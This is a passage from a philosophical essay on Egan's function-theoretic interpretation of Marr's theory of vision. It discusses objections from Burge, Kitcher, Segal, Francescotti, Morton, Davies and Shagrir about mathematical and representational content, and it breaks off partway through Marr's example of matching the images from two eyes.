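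Facchin is therefore right that a mapping does not give states definite contents. How much this weakens Egan's theory depends on whether it needs states to have definite contents.

### When the numbers do not explain the mistake

Facchin's other objection would apply even if states did represent definite numbers. It concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture as a list of numbers and assign a probability to each possible label. He argues as follows:

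1. Mathematical content explains a pattern of failures only if the failures vary with it. For example, the more the brain overestimates the vector from hand to cup, the further the hand overshoots.
2. A change to a picture that people cannot see, sometimes to a single pixel, can make a classifier choose the wrong label with high confidence. The same altered picture often fools other classifiers in the same way.
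3. Those classifiers contain different numbers, even if they share a design and training data.
4. The same failure therefore occurs with different mathematical contents, which cannot explain it.

Facchin adds that the proposed explanations rely on cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which labels a machine would give to such pictures, and people guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks fail to distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A plush toy, for example, may look like a tiger without looking to be one.

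The objection is weaker than it seems, because it counts the networks' internal settings as the relevant contents. On Egan's definition, the contents are the arguments and values of the function computed. These match across classifiers, which give the same altered picture the same wrong label. The match may come from similarities in the training pictures. Facchin also discusses an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), that classifiers rely on features that help with ordinary pictures but that small changes can disrupt. Egan could treat this as a fact about the classifiers' environment. Facchin doubts that the environment can explain the shared errors, because they seem to persist when the training set changes. But different sets of photographs may contain the same fragile patterns.

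The case does show a limit to function-theoretic explanation. Researchers already knew that classifiers compute probabilities from lists of numbers, but they were surprised to discover these errors in 2013. Recognizing an integrator is informative because mathematicians understand integration, whereas nobody has a similar understanding of the function a large classifier computes.

### The brain or the model

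Kirchhoff's objection that Egan mistakes the model for the brain also concerns which of the two the numbers belong to. He wants her to translate facts about the model into facts about neural activity. Egan replies that the mapping already does this by identifying which physical states correspond to the function's arguments and which to its values. According to the theory, the first states cause the second. She agrees that not every feature of a model describes its target, just as colors on a map may show terrain or political boundaries, or may only make the map easier to read.

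In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff compares the filter to the ideal gas law, whose derivation assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another. Scientists use the law without believing this of real gases, so he thinks they should not attribute the filter to the nervous system either. But the comparison also helps Egan. Scientists do believe that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure roughly as the law predicts. Similarly, the retina's output can follow the filter closely without the infinite area, because the distant parts of the filter contribute little. By the formula in the previous section, every weight more than 5σ from the center is less than a twenty-thousandth the size of the central weight.

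Kirchhoff accepts that the model may be approximately true. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he grants that a computer can compute the filter to any chosen precision, and he denies that his view rules out physical computation altogether. He claims only that there is no evidence that neural systems compute. But if a computer can compute the filter by approximating it, then a retina's only approximating the filter does not show that the retina doesn't compute.

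He objects more persuasively that the device must actually add, and that being interpretable as adding is not enough. Egan writes that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," and asks what more there could be to a physical system's adding than having a causal organization that we can interpret as adding.

Her answer is a reasonable defense of the claim that calculators literally add, just as a stone can literally weigh seven grams. But it doesn't show that a calculator's states represent numbers. If the device contributes only its causal organization, Kirchhoff can accept that this organization is real and still say that the numbers belong to our description of it.

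### What survives without mathematical content

Egan has moved some way toward this conclusion. In 2014 she wrote that computational structures have their mathematical contents essentially. In her reply to Kirchhoff, she calls the claim that they represent arguments and values a "trivial consequence" of saying which function the system computes. In her 2026 precis, she adds that this claim has a pragmatic rationale, "as does all content attribution". Mathematical content then looks much like the cognitive content that she assigns to the gloss.

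If she gave it up, she would lose part of her answer to Chomsky, whom she criticized for denying that the theory treats inner states as representing anything. She could also no longer say that a drunk person's brain literally misrepresents the vector from hand to cup, only that the mechanism departed from the pattern that normally brings the hand to the cup.

A more serious problem with leaving the interpretation function out of the theory is that Marr's top level would no longer specify a particular mathematical function. Shagrir points out that the theory could not then distinguish between functions that fit the same causal organization. It would specify a structure that these functions share, and we would choose the most useful function to describe that structure.

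Without mathematical content, Egan's theory would still include a device's causal organization and the facts about the environment that explain why that organization helps an animal see. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she says that specifying how a device responds to different voltages fully determines its computational description. Her argument against classifying states by what they represent in the scene would be unaffected, because it depends on their causal roles, which physical duplicates share. The theory would even come closer to her aim of explaining the mind without presupposing meaning. Marr's formula could still specify precisely what the retina does, just as "seven grams" precisely specifies the mass of a stone.

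## Burge's argument that Marr's theory classifies states by what they represent

In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), Burge argued that Marr's theory distinguishes visual states by what they represent in the scene. Egan's function-theoretic reading leaves this content out. Burge's claim was part of a larger argument that a person's mental states depend partly on the world outside the person.

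### Thoughts about water and arthritis

Burge argues against individualism, which he later defined as the view that all kinds of representational mental state are "constitutively independent of any relation to a wider reality" (quoted in Sawyer 2018, *Subjective Externalism*). The word "constitutively" limits the claim to what makes a state the state it is, since individualists accept that the world causes mental states. Burge thinks many mental states are the states they are partly because of their relations to the wider world, just as a banknote is genuine because of its origin, even if a forgery matches it in every other way. The usual way to test individualism is to compare physical duplicates in different surroundings.

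The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced this test in 1975 with a story about Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but differs chemically. If a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both say that cold water is good to drink, they are talking about different liquids. Burge applied the test to thoughts and to differences between societies. Someone who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is mistaken, because arthritis affects only the joints. His duplicate might live among people who also use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the leg bones. The duplicate's belief could then be true, so Burge concludes that it is a different belief.

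In the 1986 paper, Burge first argues that psychologists report beliefs in these everyday terms, so psychology also treats beliefs as dependent on the surroundings. Egan replies with an example from Brian Loar. Somebody finds a diary that may come from Earth or from Twin Earth, with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the writer stayed ashore without knowing which liquid was rough. The words that report a belief may therefore depend on the surroundings even if the feature that explains behavior does not.

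Marr's theory gives Burge a better case than everyday beliefs do, because a scientist had to decide how to describe its visual states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists five arguments against individualism in his work. The fourth is about perception, and in 2010 a more general argument replaced it as his main ground for anti-individualism about perception.

### The argument step by step

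Egan's reconstruction of Burge's argument has seven steps, which in plain words are these:

1. Marr's theory describes visual states as representing things in the world.
2. What a state represents depends on the physical things that normally cause it and to which it normally applies.
3. So if different things normally caused the state, it would represent something different.
4. Different things, perhaps under different laws of optics, could have caused exactly the same events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
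5. So the person could have had the same physical history but been in states that represented different things.
6. Marr's theory classifies some visual states by what they represent.
7. So the theory allows physical duplicates to be in different visual states, and individualism is false of it.

Burge thinks the theory is evidently about content, because Marr formulates its upper levels in terms of content. To show that content depends on normal causes, Burge looks at how Marr chose the elements of his representations. One of his examples, which Francescotti also discusses, is Marr's view that brightness changes have a single physical cause when filters of several widths detect them together. Marr's reason is that the causes of such changes are localized in space, not spread out like waves. Marr had to know what normally produces a pattern of activity before he could say what the pattern indicates.

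Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, calls this the argument from success because it starts from the aim of Marr's theory, which is meant to explain how people manage to see what is there. Burge says Marr assumes that the perceiver "has adapted to his or her environment sufficiently to obtain veridical information", meaning true information. Suppose a duplicate gets along equally well in a world where other things cause the same states. If we gave the duplicate's states the same contents as ours, most of them would be false, and we could not explain its success by saying it sees what is there. Burge concludes that the theory would assign different contents to the duplicate's states.

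### Shadows and cracks

In Burge's best-known example, a person often sees small shadows of a certain kind on a surface, and sees them correctly. Occasionally a crack of the same size affects the eyes in exactly the same way, and the person takes it for a shadow. We would ordinarily call this a mistake, because the person's visual state represents a shadow when there is actually a crack.

Burge then asks us to imagine the same person growing up in a world where such shadows never occur. The laws of optics are different there, so small cracks regularly produce the light patterns that small shadows produce here. The person's body, retinal patterns, nerve activity and limb movements are the same in both worlds.

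According to Burge, the person in the second world sees cracks as cracks. Shadows of the relevant kind have never caused the visual state in that world, and the person has no other contact with them, so nothing could make the state represent one. It would also be odd to say that someone who copes well has been under an illusion since birth. Others disagree about what this person sees.

| View | Person here, facing a shadow | Person here, facing a crack | Duplicate, facing a crack |
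|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Represents a shadow, correctly | Represents a shadow, wrongly | Represents a crack, correctly |
| Segal | Represents something that may be a shadow or a crack, correctly | The same, correctly | The same, correctly |
| A view that Francescotti thinks Marr's theory permits | Represents a shadow, correctly | Represents a shadow, wrongly | Represents a shadow, wrongly |
| Egan | Is in a certain computational state | Is in the same state | Is in the same state |

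Egan can add that we would naturally describe the duplicate's state as representing a crack, but she does not count that description as part of the theory.

The example works only if the marks are small. Someone who strides across a wide shadow comes to no harm, but a duplicate who makes the same movements at a wide crack may fall in, and then Burge could not appeal to the duplicate's success. Hairline marks avoid this problem because both people can ignore them.

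### Kitcher's argument without duplicates

Patricia Kitcher reached a similar conclusion from Marr's theory alone. *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (Kitcher 1988) considers what the theory implies for several philosophies of psychology, including Jerry Fodor's methodological solipsism. This principle says that psychologists should explain behavior only by features of mental states that do not depend on anything outside the person. Kitcher argued that Marr violates this principle twice, in describing what visual states represent and the constraints that help the system interpret an image. In a passage that Morton quotes, she writes that Marr's theory "makes essential reference to factors beyond the subject's skin".

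Marr's account of how we use two eyes to judge distance illustrates the role of constraints. The system has to work out which mark in the left eye's image corresponds to which mark in the right eye's. If each image contains three identical dots, there are six ways to pair them one to one, and different pairings put the dots at different distances. Marr's system follows two rules. Each mark may match at most one mark in the other image, and the difference in position between matching marks should vary smoothly almost everywhere. Marr justifies the first rule by the physical fact that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and the second by the fact that most surfaces are smooth.

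Morton, in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, replies that Kitcher confuses a rule with the reason following it works. The instruction to match each mark at most once concerns only marks in two images, and a mechanism can follow it even in a world where it gives false distances. The facts about matter explain why the results are usually true in our world.

Morton's reply works for the constraints. Kitcher's argument shows that Marr's theory includes facts about the world, but Egan now accepts that without accepting that the theory includes representational content. Kitcher's point about what visual states represent is closer to what Burge needs, but by itself it amounts to the claim that Marr's theory describes states by their content, which Egan denies.

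### From content to computation

In *Content Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir separates three claims that are easy to confuse in this debate:

- **Content impact:** what a system's states represent affects which computation the system performs.
- **Semantic externalism:** what the states represent depends partly on the system's surroundings.
- **Computational externalism:** which computation the system performs depends partly on its surroundings.

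Burge reasons that if content affects the computation, and the surroundings affect the content, then the surroundings seem to affect the computation. Content that depends on the surroundings is wide, and content that all physical duplicates share is narrow.

A computation can depend on a state's content, and that content on the surroundings, without the computation depending on the surroundings, because they might change only features of the content that don't affect the computation. Similarly, postage depends on the letter, and the letter depends on the writer's mood, but the mood may change the wording without changing the weight. Burge avoids this problem because he thinks the theory classifies states by their specific content, such as "shadow" or "crack", which differs between the two worlds.

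Shagrir agrees that content affects computation, but thinks it does so only through formal features, such as whether the things that cause a state all belong to one class. Replacing every shadow with a crack doesn't change these features, so he thinks the computation could stay the same.

Burge's critics reject different claims among the three. Egan and, by 1994, Fodor accepted that content depends on the surroundings but denied that it affects the computation. Segal thinks that Marr's theory is about content but denies that the content depends on the surroundings. Shagrir notes that Robert Wilson and Thomas Bontly argue that computation depends on the surroundings without basing this on claims about content.

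### Can a science tell physical duplicates apart?

In 1987, Fodor gave a general reason to think that Burge must be wrong. He argued that sciences classify things by what they can cause, and that physical duplicates can cause exactly the same things. As a contrast, he invented a silly classification in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when his coin is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Fodor can change every particle's kind by turning over the coin, but the change wouldn't matter to physicists. He thought it was no better to assign physical duplicates different mental states because their environments differ. He also thought this would require the environment to have a mysterious influence on the mind that left no trace in the brain.

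Burge answers the worry about mysterious influences by saying that "causation is local". The outside world affects the mind only by affecting the body, but whether we count two states as the same may still depend on facts about the world. Egan agrees with Burge on this, although she rejects his conclusion about Marr. Geologists, for instance, classify rocks as igneous or sedimentary by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved tomorrow from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

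Egan also imagines two identical answering machines. One, sold to single people, greets callers with "I love you." The other, sold to the Isle of View Hotel, greets them with "Isle of View." The messages sound the same, but a linguist would classify them differently.

Egan thinks the trouble with Fodor's particles is that the classification explains nothing that ordinary physics doesn't. Whether a classification explains anything new is a better test of Burge's proposal than Fodor's rule about causes. If classifying the two perceivers' visual states as different explains something about vision, the fact that the perceivers are duplicates is no objection to it.

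### Segal's content for both worlds

Gabriel Segal accepts that Marr's theory is about content but denies that normal causes make the content as specific as Burge thinks. On his view, the person's and the duplicate's states have the same content, which covers both shadows and cracks. Egan quotes his principle that what a state represents is "tightly constrained by what is exploited at the next stage". If the later stages of vision treat the state the same way whether a shadow or a crack produced it, they give us no reason to say that it represents one and not the other. Segal's view also lets one theory of vision cover both worlds.

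One drawback of Segal's view is that a person who takes a crack for a shadow makes no visual mistake, because the visual state represents something that may be either. Segal could say that the person goes wrong later, in judging that the mark is a shadow. His view also allows some visual mistakes, such as when a scratch on a pair of glasses causes the state and there is no mark on the wall.

Egan objects that narrow content becomes a miscellaneous list of normal causes, in which case even those mistakes may not count as mistakes. If scratches on glasses are the normal cause in some world, they must go on the list too, and the scratch then no longer produces a mistake.

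Segal has a good answer for shadows and cracks. We could describe the content as "thin dark mark on a surface", which is a single property rather than a list. If later stages use the state to work out the shape of the surface, that is a reason to include the surface in the content and leave out scratches on glasses. But this answer works only because shadows and cracks have so much in common. A description that also covered a duplicate mechanism connected to ears would have to drop the surface and the darkness, and it is unclear what would be left.

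Altschul (2015) defends Burge against a related problem. If a person sometimes mistakes one kind of thing for another, a theory of content must explain why the person's state represents only one of the kinds and not "either one or the other", which would make the mistakes impossible. Altschul argues that such either-or contents are incompatible with the view that perceptual states depend on the environment, so Burge can consistently reject them. The argument gives Segal little reason to reject them, because he does not accept that view.

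### Evidence about content and what makes it so

Francescotti agrees with Burge that Marr refers to the environment throughout. Marr asks how we represent things outside us, uses facts about the world to explain why vision is reliable, and considers which things people can see when he decides what their states represent. Francescotti denies that any of this commits Marr to wide content. One fact can be evidence for another without making it true, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence that a patient has a fever but doesn't cause the fever.

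To show that Marr's methods are compatible with narrow content, Francescotti imagines psychologists who study an unfamiliar species and are already convinced that the content of a visual state depends entirely on the brain. They still have to find out what the animals can detect. If the animals cannot see depth, the psychologists will not credit them with representations of solid shapes. If the animals detect changes in light better than people do, the psychologists may posit more filters than Marr did. They use Marr's method and refer to the environment in their finished theory, but they never accept that duplicates could differ in content.

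The story shows that a scientist can work as Marr did and still believe in narrow content. But Burge can ask whether these psychologists could keep that belief if they later found physically identical animals thriving in a world of cracks. They would have to either say that the second population is wrong most of the time or find a content that is true in both worlds. If they chose the shared content, they would have to defend something like Segal's view.

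Francescotti considers a version of this reply, on which a system processes information only if it is right most of the time, so a duplicate who gets along well cannot be wrong about most of what it sees. He answers that Marr's theory requires only the typical human visual system to be mostly right. A single person who landed in an unsuitable world could be wrong most of the time, and the theory could explain these errors by the departure from normal conditions.

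This is a fair answer for a lone traveler, but Burge, in a passage Francescotti quotes, describes a whole species "reliably and successfully interacting with a different set of objective visible properties". The typical member of such a species sees cracks and copes well, so we cannot treat its states as departures from normal conditions. Francescotti has shown that Marr's references to the environment don't establish wide content, but he has not explained how a theory like Marr's should treat that species.

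### Morton's limit on changes of content

Morton accepts more of Burge's argument than the other critics do. He thinks there could be good reasons to assign different contents to physically identical systems in different environments. But he adds that we would then have two theories, and that within one theory a difference in content always requires a difference in the nervous system.

His point turns on the interpretation function, which for him can assign magnitudes in the world, such as distances, to a mechanism's physical states.

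An imaginary frog judges distance by comparing the images in its two eyes. One of its states stands for a difference of 2 units between the images, and the next stands for a distance of 3 centimeters. On this interpretation, the frog's visual system computes a function that takes 2 to 3. In a world where light travels along bent paths, the same difference might correspond to a distance of 6 centimeters. A second interpretation, on which the system computes a function that takes 2 to 6, would fit the same physical states equally well. Morton takes Burge to be arguing, in effect, that the second interpretation would be better in the second world.

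The frog also shows why good examples are hard to find. If the second state makes its tongue shoot out 3 centimeters, the frog in the other world will miss every fly. Because that frog is not getting along well, we have no reason to reinterpret its states so that they are true. Morton says that Burge gives no convincing concrete example, though he thinks one is possible.

The example of shadows and cracks is easier to accept because the same movements suit both. But Segal's broader content is most plausible when the difference between a shadow and a crack affects neither the perceiver's movements nor the rest of its visual processing. A convincing example for Burge would need a difference that matters to the perceiver but that the same movements can deal with in both worlds.

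Morton's rule that content must stay constant within a theory is meant to stop us from changing what a state represents from one occasion to the next, which could make every perception true and would explain nothing. A person in our world who faces a crack must therefore be in a state with the same content as when facing a shadow, which is why the person can be wrong. This is consistent with Burge, who compares people in different worlds and gives the same account of the mistake. *Individualism and the Cognitive Sciences*, a 1986 dissertation by Bernard Kobes, also connects Burge's view with error, and argues that to explain both success and failure in perception, we have to classify states by the things perceivers normally interact with.

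Morton and Egan are closer than they seem. Morton's two theories of the frog describe the same physical changes and differ only in what the states stand for in the world. Egan would call these one theory with two interpretations, because she does not count such interpretations as part of the theory. We can't decide whether there are two theories or one until we know whether content belongs in a theory of vision.

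### Whether the theory classifies states by content

Egan rejects the first step of Burge's argument by denying that Marr's theory is about content. One of her reasons is that many early visual states correspond to features of the image rather than to anything in the scene. She compares Marr's descriptions of edges and surfaces to the familiar notions Niels Bohr used to make his theory of the atom easier to understand. Morton calls her point about early visual states a red herring, because a state that represents a feature of the image still represents something, and facts about the world help explain why the system picks out those features.

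Morton's more important reply is that a theorist working at the computational level must specify the function, state the conditions under which it leads from one true representation to another, and describe the features of the world that make those conditions likely to hold. Egan's account covers the function and the features of the world, but Morton thinks it leaves out the second task, because only something with content can be true.

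Lawrence Shapiro defended a similar position in *A Clearer Vision* (1997). He argued that Egan mistakes the aims of the algorithmic level, where the scientist describes how the system processes its internal symbols, for the aims of the whole theory. On his view, the theorist working at the computational level explains how the system solves a problem about the world, and these explanations refer to content that depends on the environment. Shapiro did not simply repeat Burge, however. Shagrir lists a 1993 paper by Shapiro among the challenges to Burge's argument for wide content, although *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, Egan's 1999 paper, counts the same work as externalist. One can believe that Marr's theory uses wide content without thinking that Burge's thought experiments prove it.

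These replies support Burge's claim that content appears in the theory, but his conclusion depends more on his further claim that the theory classifies states by their content. Burge treated this further claim as unproblematic. Egan's 1999 position shows that it isn't, because she held that we need content to explain how vision detects depth but denied that content determines which states are the same. Similarly, a geographer may need to mention a river's uses to explain why a town grew beside it, but can still classify rivers by length and flow.

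We can test this claim with Egan's objection to Fodor's H-particles by asking what we would learn about vision if we classified the person and the duplicate as being in different visual states. We would learn very little about why they succeed. We can explain their success by saying that both are in the same state, which small shadows normally cause in the person's environment and small cracks normally cause in the duplicate's, and that neither mark gets in the way of walking.

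Mistakes are harder to explain this way. When the person looks at a crack, we can say that something unusual has caused a state that shadows normally cause. But an unusual cause is not enough for a mistake. A doctor's hammer normally makes a knee jerk, and if the edge of a table does it instead, the jerk is not a mistake. Burge can say that the visual state is wrong because it represents a shadow and there is no shadow there. If Egan wants to do without content, she has to use what vision normally helps the person to do to explain why the visual state is a mistake and the knee jerk is not. That is difficult when the mark is so small that the person would have done the same thing whether it was a crack or a shadow.

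## Whether identical mechanisms in different settings compute the same thing

Burge's case of the shadows and cracks compares whole people in different worlds. In 1991 the philosopher Martin Davies compared single parts of two creatures' brains instead. His case raises the question of when two computations count as the same.

### The visex and the audex

Davies imagines a component of the visual system, the visex, that computes depth from binocular disparity, the difference in position between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical component, the audex, that computes some property of sound. Egan imagines swapping the two. Because the parts are identical, the swap doesn't change how either creature behaves or anything else inside it.

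The property of sound could be pitch. Suppose the seeing creature's eyes are 50 millimeters apart and point straight ahead, and each retina is 20 millimeters behind its lens. The distance to a point in millimeters is then 1,000 (50 × 20) divided by the disparity in millimeters. The hearing creature can use the same division to find pitch, because the number of vibrations per second is 1,000 divided by the length of one vibration in milliseconds.

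| Input | Output | In the visex | In the audex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | A disparity of 2 mm means a distance of 500 mm | A vibration of 2 ms means 500 vibrations a second |
| 4 | 250 | A disparity of 4 mm means a distance of 250 mm | A vibration of 4 ms means 250 vibrations a second |

Egan argues that the visex and the audex perform the same computation because identical parts allow the same groupings of physical conditions, as she says of physical duplicates in general. Marr also treated vision as the work of modules, which operate almost independently of one another. Egan concludes that what a module computes doesn't depend even on its surroundings inside the head.

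Davies holds that the visex and the audex perform different computations. In a passage that *Content Computation and Externalism* quotes, he writes that the theory of the visex "generalizes over visexes qua components of the visual system". The theory covers every visex that helps a creature to see, but not an audex used for hearing. Seeing how far away something is and hearing its pitch are different achievements, and the states involved have different contents. Burge's view also implies that the computations differ, because he classifies states by what they represent.

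On this view, a visex moved into the audex's place begins to perform a different computation, although nothing inside it has changed. This is not absurd, since a pump moved from a fountain to a fire engine begins to help put out fires. But an engineer would explain how the pump works in the same way in both places, and Egan thinks a computational theory is mainly that sort of explanation. Psychologists can keep that explanation fixed and add facts about the environment to explain why the mechanism helps its owner and why it would have been useless elsewhere.

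Neuroscientists sometimes group computations across the senses. UChicago Medicine's *The brain perceives motion the same way through both vision and touch* notes that a fingertip moving over a surface excites neighboring skin receptors one after another, much as a moving object does in the retina. The neuroscientist Christopher Pack suggests there that the brain "may prefer to reuse strategies that work particularly well". Saying that the brain reuses a strategy requires a description of it that fits both senses, and Egan offers that kind of description. Davies need not object, because scientists can use it and still have separate theories of seeing motion and feeling it.

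Even if Davies is right about the two components, his case does not refute individualism about whole people. The two creatures are not duplicates, since one creature's component is connected to eyes and the other's to ears. Someone could agree that the components compute different things because of what surrounds them in the head, and still hold that physically identical people always perform the same computations.

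### Shagrir's reconstruction of the case

Shagrir agrees with Egan about the case as she and Davies understand it, but he says they both overlook a possibility. They assume that a component's formal structure, meaning the pattern of its states and transitions described without their content, stays the same in every setting. It does in the division example, but Shagrir thinks it can change from one setting to another.

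Suppose the visex and the audex contain identical units, each with two inputs and voltages that can be low, medium or high. A unit's output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. In the visual system, low and medium voltages correlate with one kind of light intensity and high voltages with another, so a vision scientist would group medium with low. The output then counts as high only when both inputs do, so the unit is an AND gate. In the auditory system, low voltages correlate with one kind of sound intensity, and medium and high voltages with another, so a hearing scientist would group medium with high. The output then counts as high when at least one input does, so the same unit is an OR gate.

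From cases like this, Shagrir builds a new argument from Davies's materials:

1. The formal structure that serves sight in the visex can differ from the one that serves hearing in the audex.
2. Where they differ, scientists would describe the two components as performing different computations.
3. So a component can perform a different computation after it moves to a new setting.
4. The component is physically the same in both settings, so something outside it helps to determine what it computes.

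Shagrir takes the outside factor to be the formal side of content, which in this example is whether medium voltages correspond to the same class of things as low voltages or as high ones. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he places his view between Burge's and Egan's because he thinks some changes of content alter the computation and others don't.

The charge against Egan is fair, though she and Shagrir are right that identical parts allow the same groupings. That is enough to make their computations the same only if a part's computation includes every structure the part supports, or if the part's setting doesn't affect which of those structures counts.

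Shagrir's example of Mary and Paul shows the problem with counting every structure a component supports as part of its computation. Both have a component that computes depth from disparity in the same way. One neuron in Mary's has an extra stable level of activity, so her component also supports a structure that Paul's does not. If that structure counted, Mary and Paul would perform different computations when they see depth. No two brains are exactly alike, so a theory of vision might apply to only one person.

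Egan discusses a similar gate in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She maintains that how the gate responds to each voltage is an internal fact about it, and that the outside facts affecting its behavior concern causes, not "what represents what". This is a good reply to the claim about content, because which light intensities produce which voltages is a causal matter. It is less effective against the four numbered steps, where the claim is only that something outside the component matters. Her claim that the gate's responses determine what it computes also has a problem, because a full account of such responses would distinguish Mary from Paul. To treat them as computing the same thing, she has to ignore the extra level in Mary's neuron, and the obvious reason to ignore it is that it plays no part in seeing depth.

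### The parable of Visua

In "How to Think about Mental Content", Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua, which she adapted from an example of Segal's, though she says he would not accept her conclusions. Like the visex, Visua computes depth from disparity. Its states vary with edges in the scene, so scientists describe it as representing edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate called Twin Visua has states that vary with shadows instead. Tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is where, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

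An editor at MIT Press asks the scientist who wrote the standard textbook on Visua for an edition that will sell on both Earth and Twin Earth. The account of the function, the algorithm and the hardware can stay the same. But "edge" is wrong for Twin Earth and "shadow" is wrong for Earth, so the scientist writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both. Sales on Earth fall because readers dislike the new word and need an appendix to translate it back into edges. Since even "edgedow" might not suit a third planet, the editor had also hoped for an intergalactic edition with a content that would suit every environment. She gives up the idea and publishes the unchanged account of the mechanism with a separate description of its content for each world.

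Egan concludes that scientists choose descriptions of content to suit a particular audience's questions, while the account of the mechanism is the same for everyone. The philosopher Mohan Matthen accused her of ignoring the environment. In *Explaining Representation*, she replies that theorists must study the environment to find out what a system computes and why the system succeeds, but that this is no reason to build it "into the characterization of the system itself".

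Both mechanisms in the parable serve sight, unlike those in Davies's case, so one cannot count two computations on the ground that seeing and hearing are different achievements. Anyone who still counts two has to rely on the difference between representing edges and representing shadows.

The example does not show that this would be a mistake, because Egan stipulates that Visua and Twin Visua are computationally the same mechanism, which Burge would dispute. Poor sales of a book that used the word "edgedow" would show that the word is inconvenient, but many good theories use inconvenient words. The account that suits both planets is also incomplete by Egan's own standards, because she counts facts about the normal environment as part of a theory of vision. The theory for Earth has to include the fact that certain states normally occur when there is an edge, and the theory for Twin Earth has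 to include the fact that they normally occur when there is a shadow. So Egan needs two theories of vision for the same mechanism, even if neither mentions content.

The choice of content also affects what counts as an error. When a shadow causes Visua's state in poor light on Earth, the state is wrong if it represents an edge but correct if it represents an edgedow. Egan can accept both descriptions, since she thinks a mechanism misrepresents only relative to a particular task. This will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the creature has misperceived the shadow, regardless of what we want to explain.

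### Whole organisms and devices that fail

Egan and Burge each apply the same view to whole organisms as to their parts. Shagrir considers a universe of spiky objects, where Marr's rule that disparity varies smoothly does not hold. He agrees with Egan that the visual system would perform the same computation there if it used the same formal structure, but adds that the structure might differ, for instance because the eyes would receive different stimuli.

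That example is weaker than Shagrir's reconstruction of the visex and the audex. Burge's duplicates receive the same patterns of light on their retinas, so if the stimuli differ, the two people no longer have the same physical history. Shagrir would need a world in which the same stimuli produced the same voltages, but medium voltages corresponded to a different class of things. His view allows for such a world, but he gives no detailed example and says only that "perhaps" the computation of a whole visual system can change with its setting. Even then, content would make the computation depend on outside facts only if content itself depends on the surroundings, which he does not try to prove.

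The verdicts differ in another way when a device moves to a place where it no longer succeeds. Suppose the visex from the table is moved to a world where light bends so that a surface 300 millimeters away produces a disparity of 2 millimeters. The visex still gives 500, which is now wrong, but for Egan the computation is the same. Burge could agree about a visex that had only recently arrived, because its states would keep the contents that their normal causes gave them, and 500 would be a mistake about distance.

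Egan imagines a visual system like ours that appears by random mutation in an environment that does not suit it. Its states might vary with many unrelated things, or only with features of the retinal image. She thinks we could not say what the states represented, but could still say which mathematical function the device computed. A view that classifies computations by what their states represent in the scene cannot classify this one, although we can still use the division rule to predict that an input of 4 will produce an output of 250. Shagrir's view also gives no clear answer if the device supports several structures, because it performs no task successfully that would select one of them.

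This is the best case for Egan's way of grouping computations, because she can describe a device before knowing whether it helps its owner. Davies could reply that a theory of vision does not have to cover a device that never helps anyone to see. Both can be right if they want different things from a theory.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Much of the disagreement between Egan and Davies disappears if we use separate terms for what the visex and the audex share and for what distinguishes them. Both philosophers accept that the two parts are physically identical, that their states have different contents in their normal settings, and that they contribute to different abilities. Both could also accept that the parts do the same calculation but that only the visex does it as part of seeing. No experiment on the two parts could show whether "computation" should refer to the calculation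 alone or to the calculation as part of seeing.

Shagrir disagrees with the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo on a similar point. Coelho Mollo classifies devices by their complete pattern of responses, so a device with two stable levels never performs the same computation as one with three. He accepts that both may work as AND gates, but he doesn't call that a computational similarity. Shagrir agrees that the devices differ in some respects, but he compares them to a piece of wood and a piece of metal at the same temperature, which a physicist can treat as equivalent even though most of their properties differ.

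What we call a computation still affects what scientists can generalize about. If Mary and Paul never perform the same computation, a theory of how people see depth has to group them in some other way, and that grouping will serve the purpose most vision scientists expect the word "computation" to serve. This is a good reason to prefer a coarser classification than Coelho Mollo's. But the formal structure that Mary's visex shares with Paul's is enough to group them, so there is no need to group them by what they represent.

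Burge's disagreement with Egan would also remain if everyone agreed to call Visua's and Twin Visua's processes the same computation. Burge could still say that, in poor light, the creature on Earth misperceives a shadow and its twin does not, and that a theory of vision should explain the difference.

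## What Marr's question why adds to the function computed

The visex divides by disparity to find distance, but the same division would give wrong distances in a world where light bends, so a theory of vision has to include more than the division. Marr asked theorists to explain why the computed function is the right one, and Shagrir based his 2010 reading of Marr on this request. On that reading, which he later developed with Bechtel, the "what" of the computational level is a mathematical function. The "why" explains, using facts about the world, how computing that function accomplishes a visual task.

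Most interpreters think the computational level states a task in terms of content, and that explanation starts one level down, with the algorithm. Edge detection, for example, turns representations of light intensity into representations of edges. Shagrir and Bechtel agree that a theory of vision has to explain such tasks, but they deny that stating them is the computational level's main job, since scientists often knew the task already. Long before Marr had a computational theory, recordings from single cells had shown that cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. Dennett thought the word "computational" misleading, and Shagrir and Bechtel reply that it misleads only if the level does nothing except describe tasks by their content.

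Marr expected the computational level to define the mapping precisely and to demonstrate that it suits the task, and a statement of the task does neither. The common view that this level states the task still has some support in the text, because Marr's own chart of the levels puts the goal of the computation at the top. A new theory can also include facts that were already known, such as what the task is.

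### Matching the images from two eyes

To judge depth with two eyes, the visual system first has to match marks in the left image with marks in the right. Marr's illustration has four identical marks in each image, L1 to L4 and R1 to R4. Any left mark could go with any right mark, which makes 16 possible pairs, but only 4 are correct.

Marr points out that nothing in the two images rules out pairing L1 with R3. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio narrowed the choice with the two rules Kitcher discussed. Each mark may have at most one partner, and disparity must vary smoothly almost everywhere. If every mark must have a partner, there are 24 ways to pair them one to one. The table compares two of these, with the marks equally spaced. Disparity is measured as the number of places the partner has shifted.
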